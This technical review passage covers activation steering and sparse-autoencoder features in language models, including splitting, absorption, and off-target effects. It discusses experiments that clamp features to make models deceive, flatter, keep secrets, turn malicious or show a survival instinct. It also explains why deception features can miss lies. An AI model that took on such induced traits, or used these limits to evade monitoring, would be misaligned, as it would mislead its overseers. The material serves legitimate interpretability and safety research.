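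This advantage is smaller when a misaligned copy of the model exists. OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona feature by comparing average activations before and after harmful training. They could have subtracted one set of averages from the other to get a dense vector without staged examples. The feature would still be easier to interpret, because a person can read what activates it and notice the jailbreaks and villains before steering with it. To interpret a dense vector, someone has to steer with it or compare it with a dictionary of features.

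The evidence suggests that clamped features need less labelled data than dense steering vectors and make it easier to inspect the direction before using it. In most direct tests, dense vectors have induced at least as much of the trait as features have. There is very little evidence on which method has fewer side effects at an equal level of the trait, although fewer side effects is the main reason people give for preferring features.

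### Steering with single neurons

Both sides assume that finding a good direction requires training a dictionary or collecting examples. In a result from November 2026, single neurons steered about as well as trained methods, which challenges this assumption.

A neuron can be clamped in much the same way as a feature. Each neuron in a layer's feed-forward block has a value $a_k$ on every token and a fixed output direction $\mathbf{w}_k$, which it writes to the residual stream in proportion to that value. Holding it at $c$ changes the block's output by

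$$\big(c - a_k\big)\,\mathbf{w}_k$$

which is the clamping formula with a neuron in place of a feature. The directions come with the model, so there is nothing to train. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 of these neurons, more candidates than many SAE dictionaries offer.

This is surprising, since most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is why researchers began training SAEs. But steering needs only one neuron whose output direction has the desired effect, and a search through several hundred thousand may well find it. What activates the neuron matters less, because the clamp overrides its normal value. Arad and colleagues found that what activates an SAE feature can also differ from what the feature does.

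Related evidence comes from work on circuits, the sets of components responsible for a particular behavior. Circuits made of neurons can be as sparse and as faithful to the model as circuits made of SAE features, if researchers use the neurons' own values rather than the block's combined output. Part of the apparent advantage of SAEs came from comparing them with that combined output.

If clamping neurons induces traits as well as clamping features does, a dictionary isn't necessary for inducing a trait, and a successful clamp is weak evidence that the SAE has found a concept the model uses. The success might come mostly from trying many directions and keeping the best. A dictionary could still make the search easier, since its features are usually easier to label than neurons. It could also give cleaner results, because a neuron that responds to both flattery and French cooking may push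 the model toward both when clamped. To test whether features are cleaner, a researcher could try equal numbers of neurons and features, keep the one from each group that most increases flattery, adjust the clamps to produce the same rate of flattery, and compare how much each changes the model's answers on other topics.

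## When one trait is split across many features

A researcher who clamps one feature to make a model deceptive assumes that a single feature in the dictionary represents deception. SAE training doesn't guarantee this. The training loss penalizes both reconstruction error and total feature activity, and several narrow features often achieve a lower loss than one broad feature.

### Why training produces narrow features

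Suppose deceptive text comes in two varieties, lying and withholding information. Lying produces the activation $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{p}$ and withholding produces $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{q}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ is the part they share, $\mathbf{p}$ is specific to lying, and $\mathbf{q}$ is specific to withholding. All three are unit vectors at right angles to each other.

Most people would probably want three features, one each for $\mathbf{s}$, $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$. On any lie, two of them are active, each with a value of 1. The penalty multiplies each value by the length of the feature's decoder direction, so the total is 2. A dictionary with only two features, whose directions are $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{q}$, has one active feature per lie. Its direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly,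 so the two-feature dictionary has the lower loss, even though neither of its features represents deception in general.

If the dictionary had room for only one feature, the average, $\mathbf{s}+(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{q})/2$, would give the best reconstruction. This broad deception feature couldn't distinguish lying from withholding. With room for a second feature, training can remove the remaining error by replacing the broad feature with the two narrow ones. Because of this replacement, called feature splitting, a bigger dictionary may have no general feature for a trait that a smaller one represents with a single feature.

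*Do sparse autoencoders find true features*, an online discussion, suggests that splitting may also leave rarer concepts with no feature at all, even as part of a combination. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE whose sparsity setting allows too few active features per token merges concepts that tend to occur together, and most commonly used SAEs allow too few. A "deception" feature from such an SAE might partly represent crime, for example.

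### From one San Francisco feature to eleven

Templeton and colleagues give an example of splitting in Sonnet. The dictionary of 1 million features has one feature for San Francisco, the dictionary of 4 million has two, and the dictionary of 34 million has eleven. The features in the larger dictionaries represent more specific concepts, and their directions are close to that of the original. The number of San Francisco features grew roughly in line with the number of working features, though this may be a coincidence because it is only one concept. The two larger dictionaries also contain a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

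The internal-conflict feature that made Sonnet admit it couldn't forget a word may also split in larger dictionaries, as the San Francisco feature did. It comes from the smallest dictionary. Among its neighbors across the three dictionaries, features for balancing tradeoffs are close to those for opposing principles and legal conflict, and fairly far from those for guilt, reluctance and emotional struggle. Someone repeating the experiment with a larger dictionary might have to choose between a feature for legal conflict and one for guilt, and only one of them might have the same effect.

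Some varieties of a trait may have no feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary is more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text exceeds roughly one divided by the number of working features. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working features. Text about an AI misleading its developers about its goals is presumably much rarer than text about San Francisco, so this kind of deception may not have its own feature. The dictionary could still represent it by combining features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

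Whether a feature is "the" deception feature depends partly on the size of the dictionary. A feature may cover deception broadly in a small dictionary, but in a large one it is probably one of several deception features. The kind of deception a safety researcher wants may then exist only as a combination of features.

### When a specific feature takes over

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a problem that is harder to notice, which they call feature absorption. The dictionary keeps a general feature, but that feature stays off in some cases where it should be on, because a more specific feature activates instead.

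Chanin and colleagues' main example is a Gemma 2 2B feature that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" is active instead, and its decoder direction includes a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the general feature's. The "short" feature is about five times as active, so the two features contribute similar amounts of the "starts with S" direction. When they turned off the "short" feature, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's decoder direction, turning the feature off had no significant effect.

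Absorption also lowers the sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues built a toy model in which a general concept is present 25% of the time and a specific one 5% of the time, always together with the general one. If the SAE keeps the two separate, the average penalty is $0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$. If the specific feature's direction includes the general concept, the general feature can stay off when both are present, and the penalty falls to 0.25. These figures ignore the length of the decoder directions. Templeton and colleagues used a penalty that counts length, and absorption would still lower that penalty, to about 0.27.

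Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Absorption can also be partial. When they let the strength of the general concept vary, its feature sometimes stayed active, but at 0.22 instead of 1.

They warn that absorption makes features unreliable for tracking behavior such as deception. Absorption could help explain why four GemmaScope features with deception labels were inactive during most of the lies in the secret-faction game. For example, a feature for bluffing in games might have absorbed the deception component. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility means that an inactive deception feature doesn't show that the model is honest.

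Absorption should matter less for inducing a trait than for detecting it. In the toy model, the encoder for the general feature misses some cases, but its decoder direction is still correct, and a clamp adds that direction even in the cases the encoder misses. Absorption mainly changes how much the clamp adds. If a specific feature already supplies the general concept at a strength of 1, the general feature has an activation of zero, so clamping it at 2 adds the full 2 and brings the total to 3 instead of 2. Clamping the general feature to zero would do nothing here, so failing to stop a lie this way is weak evidence against the feature's role in lying.

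### A different dictionary from each training run

Chance also affects which features a dictionary contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. They matched the features of two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder template and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same counterpart in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

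Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features each for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

A feature can have a clear label and still not appear in another dictionary. One feature found in only one of two dictionaries was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other was active on fragments of words, often foreign ones. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries overlapped less, and that ReLU SAEs with a penalty on feature values overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features. Sonnet's dictionaries are of the type that overlapped more, but they are very large, so it's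 hard to guess how many of their features would appear again in another dictionary.

Very small dictionaries can be stable across training runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match rate of 93.3% across five runs for SAEs with only 15 features. But 15 features would hardly be enough to distinguish between kinds of deception.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that an average feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most of the features that almost never recurred were rarely active and responded to surface details of the text. Explanations of these unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Removing the unstable features did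 little damage. They also occupied much the same region of activation space in every training run, which suggests that each run divides that region differently rather than learning pure noise.

A broad deception feature could well be stable, since it has little to do with spelling, but narrow deception features are less likely to be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary substantially.

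The features a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on less data for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million activations. Only 2% of features matched closely after 5 million activations, and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the full dictionary. A dictionary can therefore do well on reconstruction, the usual quality check, even though many of its features would change with more training. More data did not consistently reduce absorption.

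If clamping feature 268551 makes Sonnet plan to lie, that result holds however the SAE came to learn the feature's direction. But splitting a trait across many features undermines the claim that this feature is the unit Sonnet itself uses to represent secrecy, or that another researcher's SAE would contain it.

### Three sarcasm features

OpenAI's persona study has the clearest example of one trait split across several features, although the researchers added the features' directions instead of clamping the features. Three of the ten features that made GPT-4o malicious are mainly about sarcasm. In ordinary text, one is most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, another on sarcastic speech reported in the third person, and the third on sarcastic quotes from fictional characters.

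In chat logs, all three features are most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. A researcher who searched with prompts like these could easily mistake any one of them for the only sarcasm feature. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the three features' decoder directions were more similar to each other than those of random features, but not equivalent. All three come from one dictionary, so there is no direct evidence that they split from a single feature in a smaller dictionary.

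Each sarcasm feature produces a different mix of bad behavior, so choosing only one would have given a misleading picture of what sarcasm does to the model. For example, steering with the feature for sarcasm and satire can cause factual errors, while the feature for sarcasm in fiction has the strongest effect on how often the answers are satirical or absurd.

Clamping keeps a feature active in every context, but a narrow feature may have little effect in contexts that a related feature normally covers. If a deception feature activates mostly on dialogue in novels, clamping it might make characters in the model's stories lie without changing how the model reports software test results. A researcher who checked only one of these settings would either wrongly reject the feature or overestimate how broadly it works.

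Clamping one feature can also create a combination of active features that rarely or never occurs in ordinary use. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on obviously bad advice, the sarcasm-and-satire and sarcasm-in-fiction features tended to become more active. Fine-tuning on subtly bad advice tended to raise an understatement feature instead. Models that become malicious through training therefore have several of these features raised at once, in a pattern that depends on the training, but clamping one feature doesn't raise the others that usually accompany it.

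Clamping all the related features together can be just as unnatural. In the example of lying and withholding, turning on both narrow features adds $2\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{q}$ to the activation, although $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ never occur together in the text. The result might be something other than a mixture of lying and withholding, since Hewitt found two steering vectors whose sum steered toward an unrelated third task.

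### Why steering several features might help

There is still a reasonable argument for steering them together. A push along $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{p}$ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the shared direction $\mathbf{s}$. If $n$ narrow features share $\mathbf{s}$ and each has its own specific part at right angles to the others, the similarity between their sum and $\mathbf{s}$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1}}$$

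which is 0.82 for two features and 0.94 for eight. The shared part adds up while the specific parts point in different directions, much as noise averages out of a dense vector built from many examples.

However, each feature needs a lower strength when several are used together. Eight such features, each at the strength that works for one alone, produce a combined push six times as long as a single feature's. If the right length for one is half the typical activation length, as it was for the Eiffel Tower feature, the combined push would be three times the typical activation length and would probably reduce the output to gibberish.

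### Eight Eiffel Tower features

In the experiment that made Llama 3.1 8B talk about the Eiffel Tower, steering with a single feature gave disappointing results, so the researchers tried several at once. They found 19 features that clearly referred to the tower, in dictionaries for seven layers. They dropped those in the earliest and latest layers, which left eight features in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Trying every combination of strengths would have taken too long, so they used Bayesian optimization, which estimates how the score depends on the strengths and uses that estimate to choose the next settings to try.

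They first combined two features, from layers 15 and 19, and then all eight. Fluency and instruction-following improved, but the tower appeared slightly less often. They describe the overall gain as marginal and suggest that the optimization may have missed the best setting because the scores were noisy, or that the features were redundant. The features in layers 15 and 19 shared several of their most activating passages.

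Redundancy seems likely to me on the mechanics alone.

Steering at layer 11 changes the residual stream, and that change persists into later layers, where it may already activate the tower features. A clamp adds only the difference between a feature's current value and its target, so the later clamps would then add little. The experiment is also an imperfect test of whether steering can recombine a split concept, because splitting happens within one dictionary, and the layer 15 dictionary had only one clear Eiffel Tower feature.

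### Adding a feature's neighbors

Liu and colleagues worked within a single layer. Existing methods rank features by how differently they behave on two sets of examples and add a weighted sum of the top $k$, usually a hundred or more. Liu and colleagues suspected that splitting leaves some useful features too low in this ranking. They go down the list, taking each high-ranking "core" feature and its neighbors, the features in the top $2k$ with the most similar decoder directions, until they have $k$ features. Neighbors that are less similar to a core feature get lower weights.

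They applied this to four ranking methods, two models (Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B) and three tasks: writing positively, avoiding toxic language, and answering from a supplied text when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points (median about 1.2). Seventeen of these gains were statistically significant at a lenient 10% threshold. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, the success rate rose in 11 of 12 comparisons.

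The biggest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, came from Llama 2 on the toxicity task. It deserves some caution because meaningless text counts as a success if it isn't toxic. The same ranking method made the model produce such text with larger sets of features. Liu and colleagues used only 100 features here to avoid this, and their fluency score stayed about the same.

A separate test on Gemma 2 2B shows more clearly that the choice of neighbors matters. The figures are the percentage of nontoxic outputs under each ranking method:

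| Features added | Ranked by average activation | Ranked by frequency | Ranked by both | Ranked by mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 68.6 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 70.4 |
| Core features only | 65.6 | 64.6 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| Core plus random features from the pool | 67.0 | 65.6 | 64.1 | 69.1 |
| Ten times as many features | 66.2 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Core plus neighbors | 70.2 | 67.7 | 70.1 | 71.6 |

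Neighbors did better than random features by 2 to 6 points, while simply adding more features made the results worse.

It is less clear that the neighbors are fragments of a split concept. In the examples Liu and colleagues list for the toxicity task, a feature for anger has sensible neighbors, such as one for profanity, but their cosine similarities are only about 0.2, below the researchers' chance threshold of 0.24. Some of the closest pairs look unrelated, such as a feature for differing values in relationships and one for programming errors, which have a similarity of 0.44. The labels may be wrong, or similar directions may help for some reason other than shared meaning.

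### Why the two results differ

The results are closer than "marginal" and "consistent improvement" suggest. The Eiffel Tower experimenters calculated that, with 400 prompts per method, they could detect only differences of at least about 14% of a standard deviation. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50%, that is about 7 percentage points. Although their score wasn't a yes-or-no outcome, they probably would not have detected a gain as small as Liu and colleagues' median.

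The two experiments also made different comparisons. The Eiffel Tower experiment compared one feature with eight, whereas Liu and colleagues compared two large sets of the same size. A single good feature may be nearly enough for a landmark. Toxic language takes many forms, so a combination of features has more to cover, and the same is probably true of deception and flattery.

The two studies also scored answers differently. An Eiffel Tower answer scored zero if it failed on the concept, the instruction or fluency, so extra features had to help with one without harming the others. Liu and colleagues measured task success and, for two of the three tasks, fluency, using a simple metric based on word sequences, which could miss an answer that reads smoothly but ignores the request.

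A weighted sum of a hundred features resembles a dense vector with most of its components removed. This may be an advantage, since all four ranking methods beat an ordinary dense vector in five of the six combinations of model and task, even without neighbors. But the sum loses much of the appeal of a single feature, because it is hard to read a hundred labels and predict the features' combined effect.

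For traits, the closest evidence is the survival-instinct experiment with Llama 3 8B, in which a handful of features had little effect and a larger set worked better. The researchers added those features to a dense vector, so the result doesn't show that clamping them alone would induce the trait. But it does suggest that failing to induce a trait by clamping one feature is only weak evidence that the dictionary as a whole couldn't induce it.

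## Off-target effects and how to test for them

Clamping a feature to make a model flatter its users may also change the political views it expresses or how accurately it does arithmetic. Researchers call these unintended changes off-target effects.

### Twenty-nine features in Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months after the Golden Gate demonstration, steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features and ran standard tests on the steered model. Most of the features concerned social bias or politics. Three concerned agreement or empathy, including the "yeah me too" feature, but the paper didn't test for flattery.

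According to the post, the team added a constant multiple of each feature's direction. The post refers readers to *Scaling Monosemanticity* for the exact procedure, but the researchers there clamped features instead.

The team tried strengths from −20 to 20, a range it calls arbitrary. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, held up between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and dropped sharply beyond that. The range was much the same for questions about biomedical research. If these strengths are multiples of each feature's maximum, as in the earlier work, the flattery and secrecy demonstrations in Sonnet used strengths at the edge of that range, and the scam email, at ten times the maximum, was well outside it.

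Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example of steering too strongly in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. They asked Sonnet to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, Sonnet offered several endings, some with "she" and one with "he". With a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" at strength 5, it wrote that she answered politely, then explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At strength 12, it didn't mention the nurse and rambled about women in elementary teaching.

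Off-target effects also appeared inside the safe range. Raising the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 increased Sonnet's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. Even the increase in gender bias is odd, because the feature supposedly represents awareness of bias. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may overemphasize gender, which the test counts as bias. The nurse answer at a strength of 5 fits that explanation.

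The political results are more striking. The team gave Sonnet multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration and counted how often it chose the anti-abortion or anti-immigration answer. The table shows how much that rate changed, in percentage points, as the strength rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature added | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to abortion | +50 | +21.6 |
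| Left-wing ideology | −47 | about −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | not given | +3.9 |

The anti-abortion feature moved the immigration answers more than five times as far as the immigration feature did. Part of that gap probably reflects a poor choice of immigration feature. Its label describes a claim about immigrants and jobs, and the feature may activate on text that rebuts the claim as well as on text that makes it. But a shift of 21.6 points is still large, and the passages that activate an abortion feature give no reason to expect it.

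Prompting had similar side effects. When Durmus and colleagues changed Sonnet's prompt from generally pro-abortion-rights views to generally anti-abortion ones, its anti-abortion answers rose from 12.8% to 83%, and its anti-immigration answers rose from 16.3% to 51.45%. The unintended change was half as large as the intended one, compared with 43% as large for the anti-abortion feature. The two methods therefore look about equally specific here, which suggests that much of the link between the topics lies in Sonnet rather than in the dictionary. The prompts' effects were also erratic, since a strongly pro-abortion-rights prompt produced 40.85% anti-immigration answers, compared with 16.3% for the milder version.

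Some effects were broader than intended but beneficial. Clamping features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of the test, though clamping the neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy.

None of the 29 features was a random control, and the team estimated each answer rate from only ten samples per question. With so many features and tests, a few large shifts would occur by chance. The 21.6-point shift looks too large to be due to chance alone, but we can't tell from this study how often a typical feature has a side effect of that size.

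### Where side effects come from

Overlapping directions are the simplest cause. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, describes how this works for small pushes. Let $\phi_j(\mathbf{x})$ be the value of feature $j$ in a later layer when the activation at the steered layer is $\mathbf{x}$. Adding $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$ changes that value by approximately

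$$\Delta \phi_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla \phi_j(\mathbf{x})\cdot \mathbf{d}_i$$

Every later feature that is sensitive to part of $\mathbf{d}_i$ moves, in proportion to the strength. For a clamp, $\alpha$ becomes $c - f_i$.

Overlap between features also produces some of the intended effect. In Gemma 2 9B, Khan and colleagues compared refusal features that needed little strength with ones that needed a lot. The neighbors of the low-strength features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbors of the high-strength ones. Pushing on a feature therefore seems to push on neighboring directions too, which helps if they share the target behavior and causes a side effect if they don't.

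Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this into a single number. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along all meaningful directions $\mathbf{f}$ other than the target:

$$\Big\langle \big(\mathbf{f}\cdot(\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x})\big)^2 \Big\rangle_{\mathbf{f}}$$

The researchers apply this measure to activations rescaled to length 1. Ignoring the rescaling, a clamp gives $(c-f_i)^2\,\langle(\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)^2\rangle$, so doubling the push $(c-f_i)$ quadruples the estimated damage. Nobody has a complete list of the meaningful directions $\mathbf{f}$, so the researchers estimate the average over them from how activations vary in ordinary text. In Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this measure rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Stronger steering would probably raise the measure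 and lower accuracy even if overlap weren't the cause, so the correlations are weaker evidence that overlap causes the damage than they seem.

A feature's decoder direction can also contain other concepts because they occur with its main concept in the training text. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with only one feature on artificial data with two concepts. The second concept appeared only alongside the first, and only a fifth of the time. The feature's direction included the second concept at about a quarter of the strength of the first, because representing both imperfectly gives a better reconstruction than representing one perfectly. Clamping that feature would add some of the second concept to every token. When the first concept made the second less likely, the direction included a negative amount of the second, so clamping would subtract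 some of it.

This mixing, which they call hedging, happens when a dictionary is too small to give both concepts their own features. They found some hedging in every language-model dictionary they tested, the largest of which had 65,536 features. Larger dictionaries had much less of it, so Sonnet's dictionaries may have little, although they also miss many concepts. Enlarging the dictionary doesn't fully solve the problem, because absorption tends to get worse as hedging decreases.

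Training can also link two behaviors in the model itself, regardless of the dictionary. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tested this directly by adding a dense vector for one behavior and measuring a different one. In the original Qwen3.5-9B, the second behavior stayed at 0% at every layer and strength tested. After fine-tuning that coupled the two behaviors, steering toward the first also elicited the second. If abortion and immigration occur together in Sonnet's training text, even a perfect abortion feature could change Sonnet's answers on immigration.

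Strong clamps may also affect later layers in ways that small ones don't reveal. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer toward different directions, without changing their length, and measured the change near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect. The researchers call this range a plateau and think it reflects error correction, which a model would need in order to compute in superposition. A strong clamp could push activations off the plateau, so that interference the model normally suppresses begins to affect the output.

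They also tested whether models are especially sensitive to directions that represent a single concept. They fitted an exponent $p$ to each pair of directions. If each direction alone leaves the plateau after the same push, an equal mixture needs a push larger by a factor of

$$2^{\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{p}}$$

For random directions, $p$ was about 2, so mixing made no difference. For differences of averages, $p$ was about 2.3, so the mixture needed a push about 5% larger. SAE directions fell in between. The extra sensitivity to unmixed directions of these last two kinds appears real but small.

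The last cause is steering the user's words. Anthropic's team steered the whole prompt and suggested that steering only the reply might give cleaner results, though it would also give weaker ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used a system prompt to make Qwen3.6-27B dishonest and then steered it back toward honesty. The best honesty score was about 80 when every token was steered, but about 50 when only the reply was. The paper suggests that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer. If so, part of the apparent change in the model's character is a change in how it processes its instructions.

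The usable steering strength is also much lower when the prompt is steered. The experiments in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used multipliers of up to 3 when steering every token, up to 5 when steering only the prompt, and up to 50 for Gemma and 80 for Llama when steering only the output. A researcher who wants fewer off-target effects could reasonably start by steering only the output, at a higher strength.

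### Predicting side effects in advance

Measuring side effects requires generating and grading many answers, so predicting them from the unsteered model would save a lot of work. Duan tested whether simple statistics can identify features that steer cleanly, using 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction, with a strength of 1, to the last token of short passages. A clean feature had to be stable, changing the next-word scores consistently across passages, and have little collateral spread, disturbing few features in a later layer relative to the size of its effect.

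The predictors included how closely neighboring features crowd a feature's direction, how often other features are active at the same time, and how strongly the direction affects next-word scores. The table gives the correlation between prediction and measurement for features that Duan left out when fitting the model. The last column describes a separate test on new text, which compared the features that Duan's method ranked cleanest with those it ranked messiest.

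| Model | Stability | Later features disturbed | Advantage of the "clean" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | More stable, 13% less spread |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | More stable only |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 4% less spread only |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 26% less spread only |

The general approach transferred between models better than any particular rule. Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2, while the effect on next-word scores was the best predictor of disturbed features in Llama. Even within Llama, switching to a dictionary four times as large changed the benefit from less spread to more stability. A researcher would therefore have to refit the predictor for each model and dictionary, after first steering with a few hundred features.

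It's also doubtful that these forecasts hold at the strengths that induce traits. In the assistant version of the same Llama model, the Eiffel Tower feature, which came from a different dictionary, needed a strength of about 8 on every token. In GPT-2, the advantage in spread had already weakened at a strength of 2. A disturbed feature in a later layer also may not change anything a user would notice.

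Khan and colleagues used crowding to predict how much strength a feature needs. Features with closer neighbors needed less. The correlation reached −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B but only −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B, and there was essentially none among the Qwen3 8B features that responded at all. The researchers left side effects to future work. Crowding could increase or reduce them, since in GPT-2 a crowded feature disturbed more of the later features at a given strength, but it may also need less strength.

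Predicting changes in behavior is closer to what a safety researcher needs. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviors in three open models while steering with dense vectors for about 50 of them. A judge model scored every answer on every behavior, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They found side effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviors they tested, or roughly 22 to 33 per steered behavior. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Several earlier studies they cite report that steering toward something harmless, such as an output style, can also weaken a model's refusals.

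About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became either longer and more helpful-sounding or shorter and plainer. Many side effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. Even the best version of the measure explained at most 23% of the variation.

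Their own forecast uses

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W\mathbf{v}_i)\cdot \mathbf{r}_j$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the steering vector, $W$ is a matrix that estimates how a change at the steered layer carries through to a later one, and $\mathbf{r}_j$ is a direction in that later layer that detects behavior $j$. They fitted $W$ and $\mathbf{r}_j$ on text from the unsteered model. For the side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction of change right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size than a simple average of how much each behavior usually moves.

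This formula doesn't require a dense vector, so a researcher could replace $\mathbf{v}_i$ with a decoder direction, although Ong and colleagues didn't test that. A forecast that is wrong about a quarter of the time can help researchers decide which side effects to test for first, but it can't replace the tests.

### Vectors built to limit side effects

One can also search for a steering vector with fewer side effects, instead of predicting those of a given feature. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) use an SAE to measure the effects of steering, then work backward to find a vector with the effects they want. To measure how a vector changes the text, they generate samples with and without it, run both sets through the unsteered model, and record the difference in each feature's average activation.

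A feature's effects can differ greatly from its label. One Gemma 2 2B feature is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but adding its direction made the model write the digits of years. The researchers picked this example because it is striking. The effect makes sense because a year usually follows the month. A feature for accusations of lying might similarly produce denials.

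They measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, setting the strength of each so that it damaged the model's predictions by the same amount. They then fitted a linear function, $\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{x}M + \mathbf{b}$, which predicts the effects $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ from the vector $\mathbf{x}$. To increase feature $j$, they steer with

$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{M\mathbf{b}}{\|M\mathbf{b}\|}$$

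The column $M_j$ is the direction that most increases feature $j$ in the steered text. The term on the right subtracts the effects that steering tends to have regardless of the vector.

The formula doesn't explicitly penalize effects on other features, but Chalnev and colleagues explain that the way they set the strengths does. A direction that disturbs many features damages the model quickly, so they gave it a low strength, and its effects in the data are small.

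The method was tested on nine subjects and scored by multiplying a score for the intended content by a score for coherence. All the methods added vectors at every token.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, average | Gemma 2 2B, praise | Gemma 2 9B, average | Gemma 2 9B, praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Dense vector | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Targeted vector | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

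Praise, the subject closest to flattery, is one of the few cases in which a single feature clearly beat a dense vector. But these models hadn't been trained as assistants. They were continuing the words "I think", so they were writing text that contained praise rather than flattering a user.

The targeted vectors did best on average, but their scores don't directly measure side effects. Chalnev and colleagues rated only the intended content and coherence, so a targeted vector for praise could have changed the model's politics without affecting its score. Coherence also rose slightly at low strengths, but they suspect this may be an artifact, because the subtracted term made the model use more proper nouns and the judge may have rated such text higher. Their main method can target only concepts that already have a feature in the dictionary, so it couldn't target a kind of deception that lacks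 its own feature.

### A test plan for an induced trait

None of the demonstrations of clamped traits in Sonnet included a full set of tests for side effects. If a researcher clamped a feature in an open model and the model started to flatter its users, six tests would show fairly well whether the clamping induced flattery without side effects.

To test a clamp meant to induce flattery, the researcher should first set aside prompts that were not used to choose the feature or tune the clamp. These should be of different kinds from the tuning prompts. If the tuning prompts were all about poems, the new ones could include business plans, code and holiday photos. Some should give the model nothing to flatter, such as a request to convert miles to kilometers. If the clamp works as intended, the model will flatter about as often on the new prompts that offer something to flatter as on the tuning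 prompts, and its unit conversions will look the same as they do without the clamp. Flattery only for poems would suggest that the feature is too narrow, while flattery in the conversions would suggest that the clamp is too strong.

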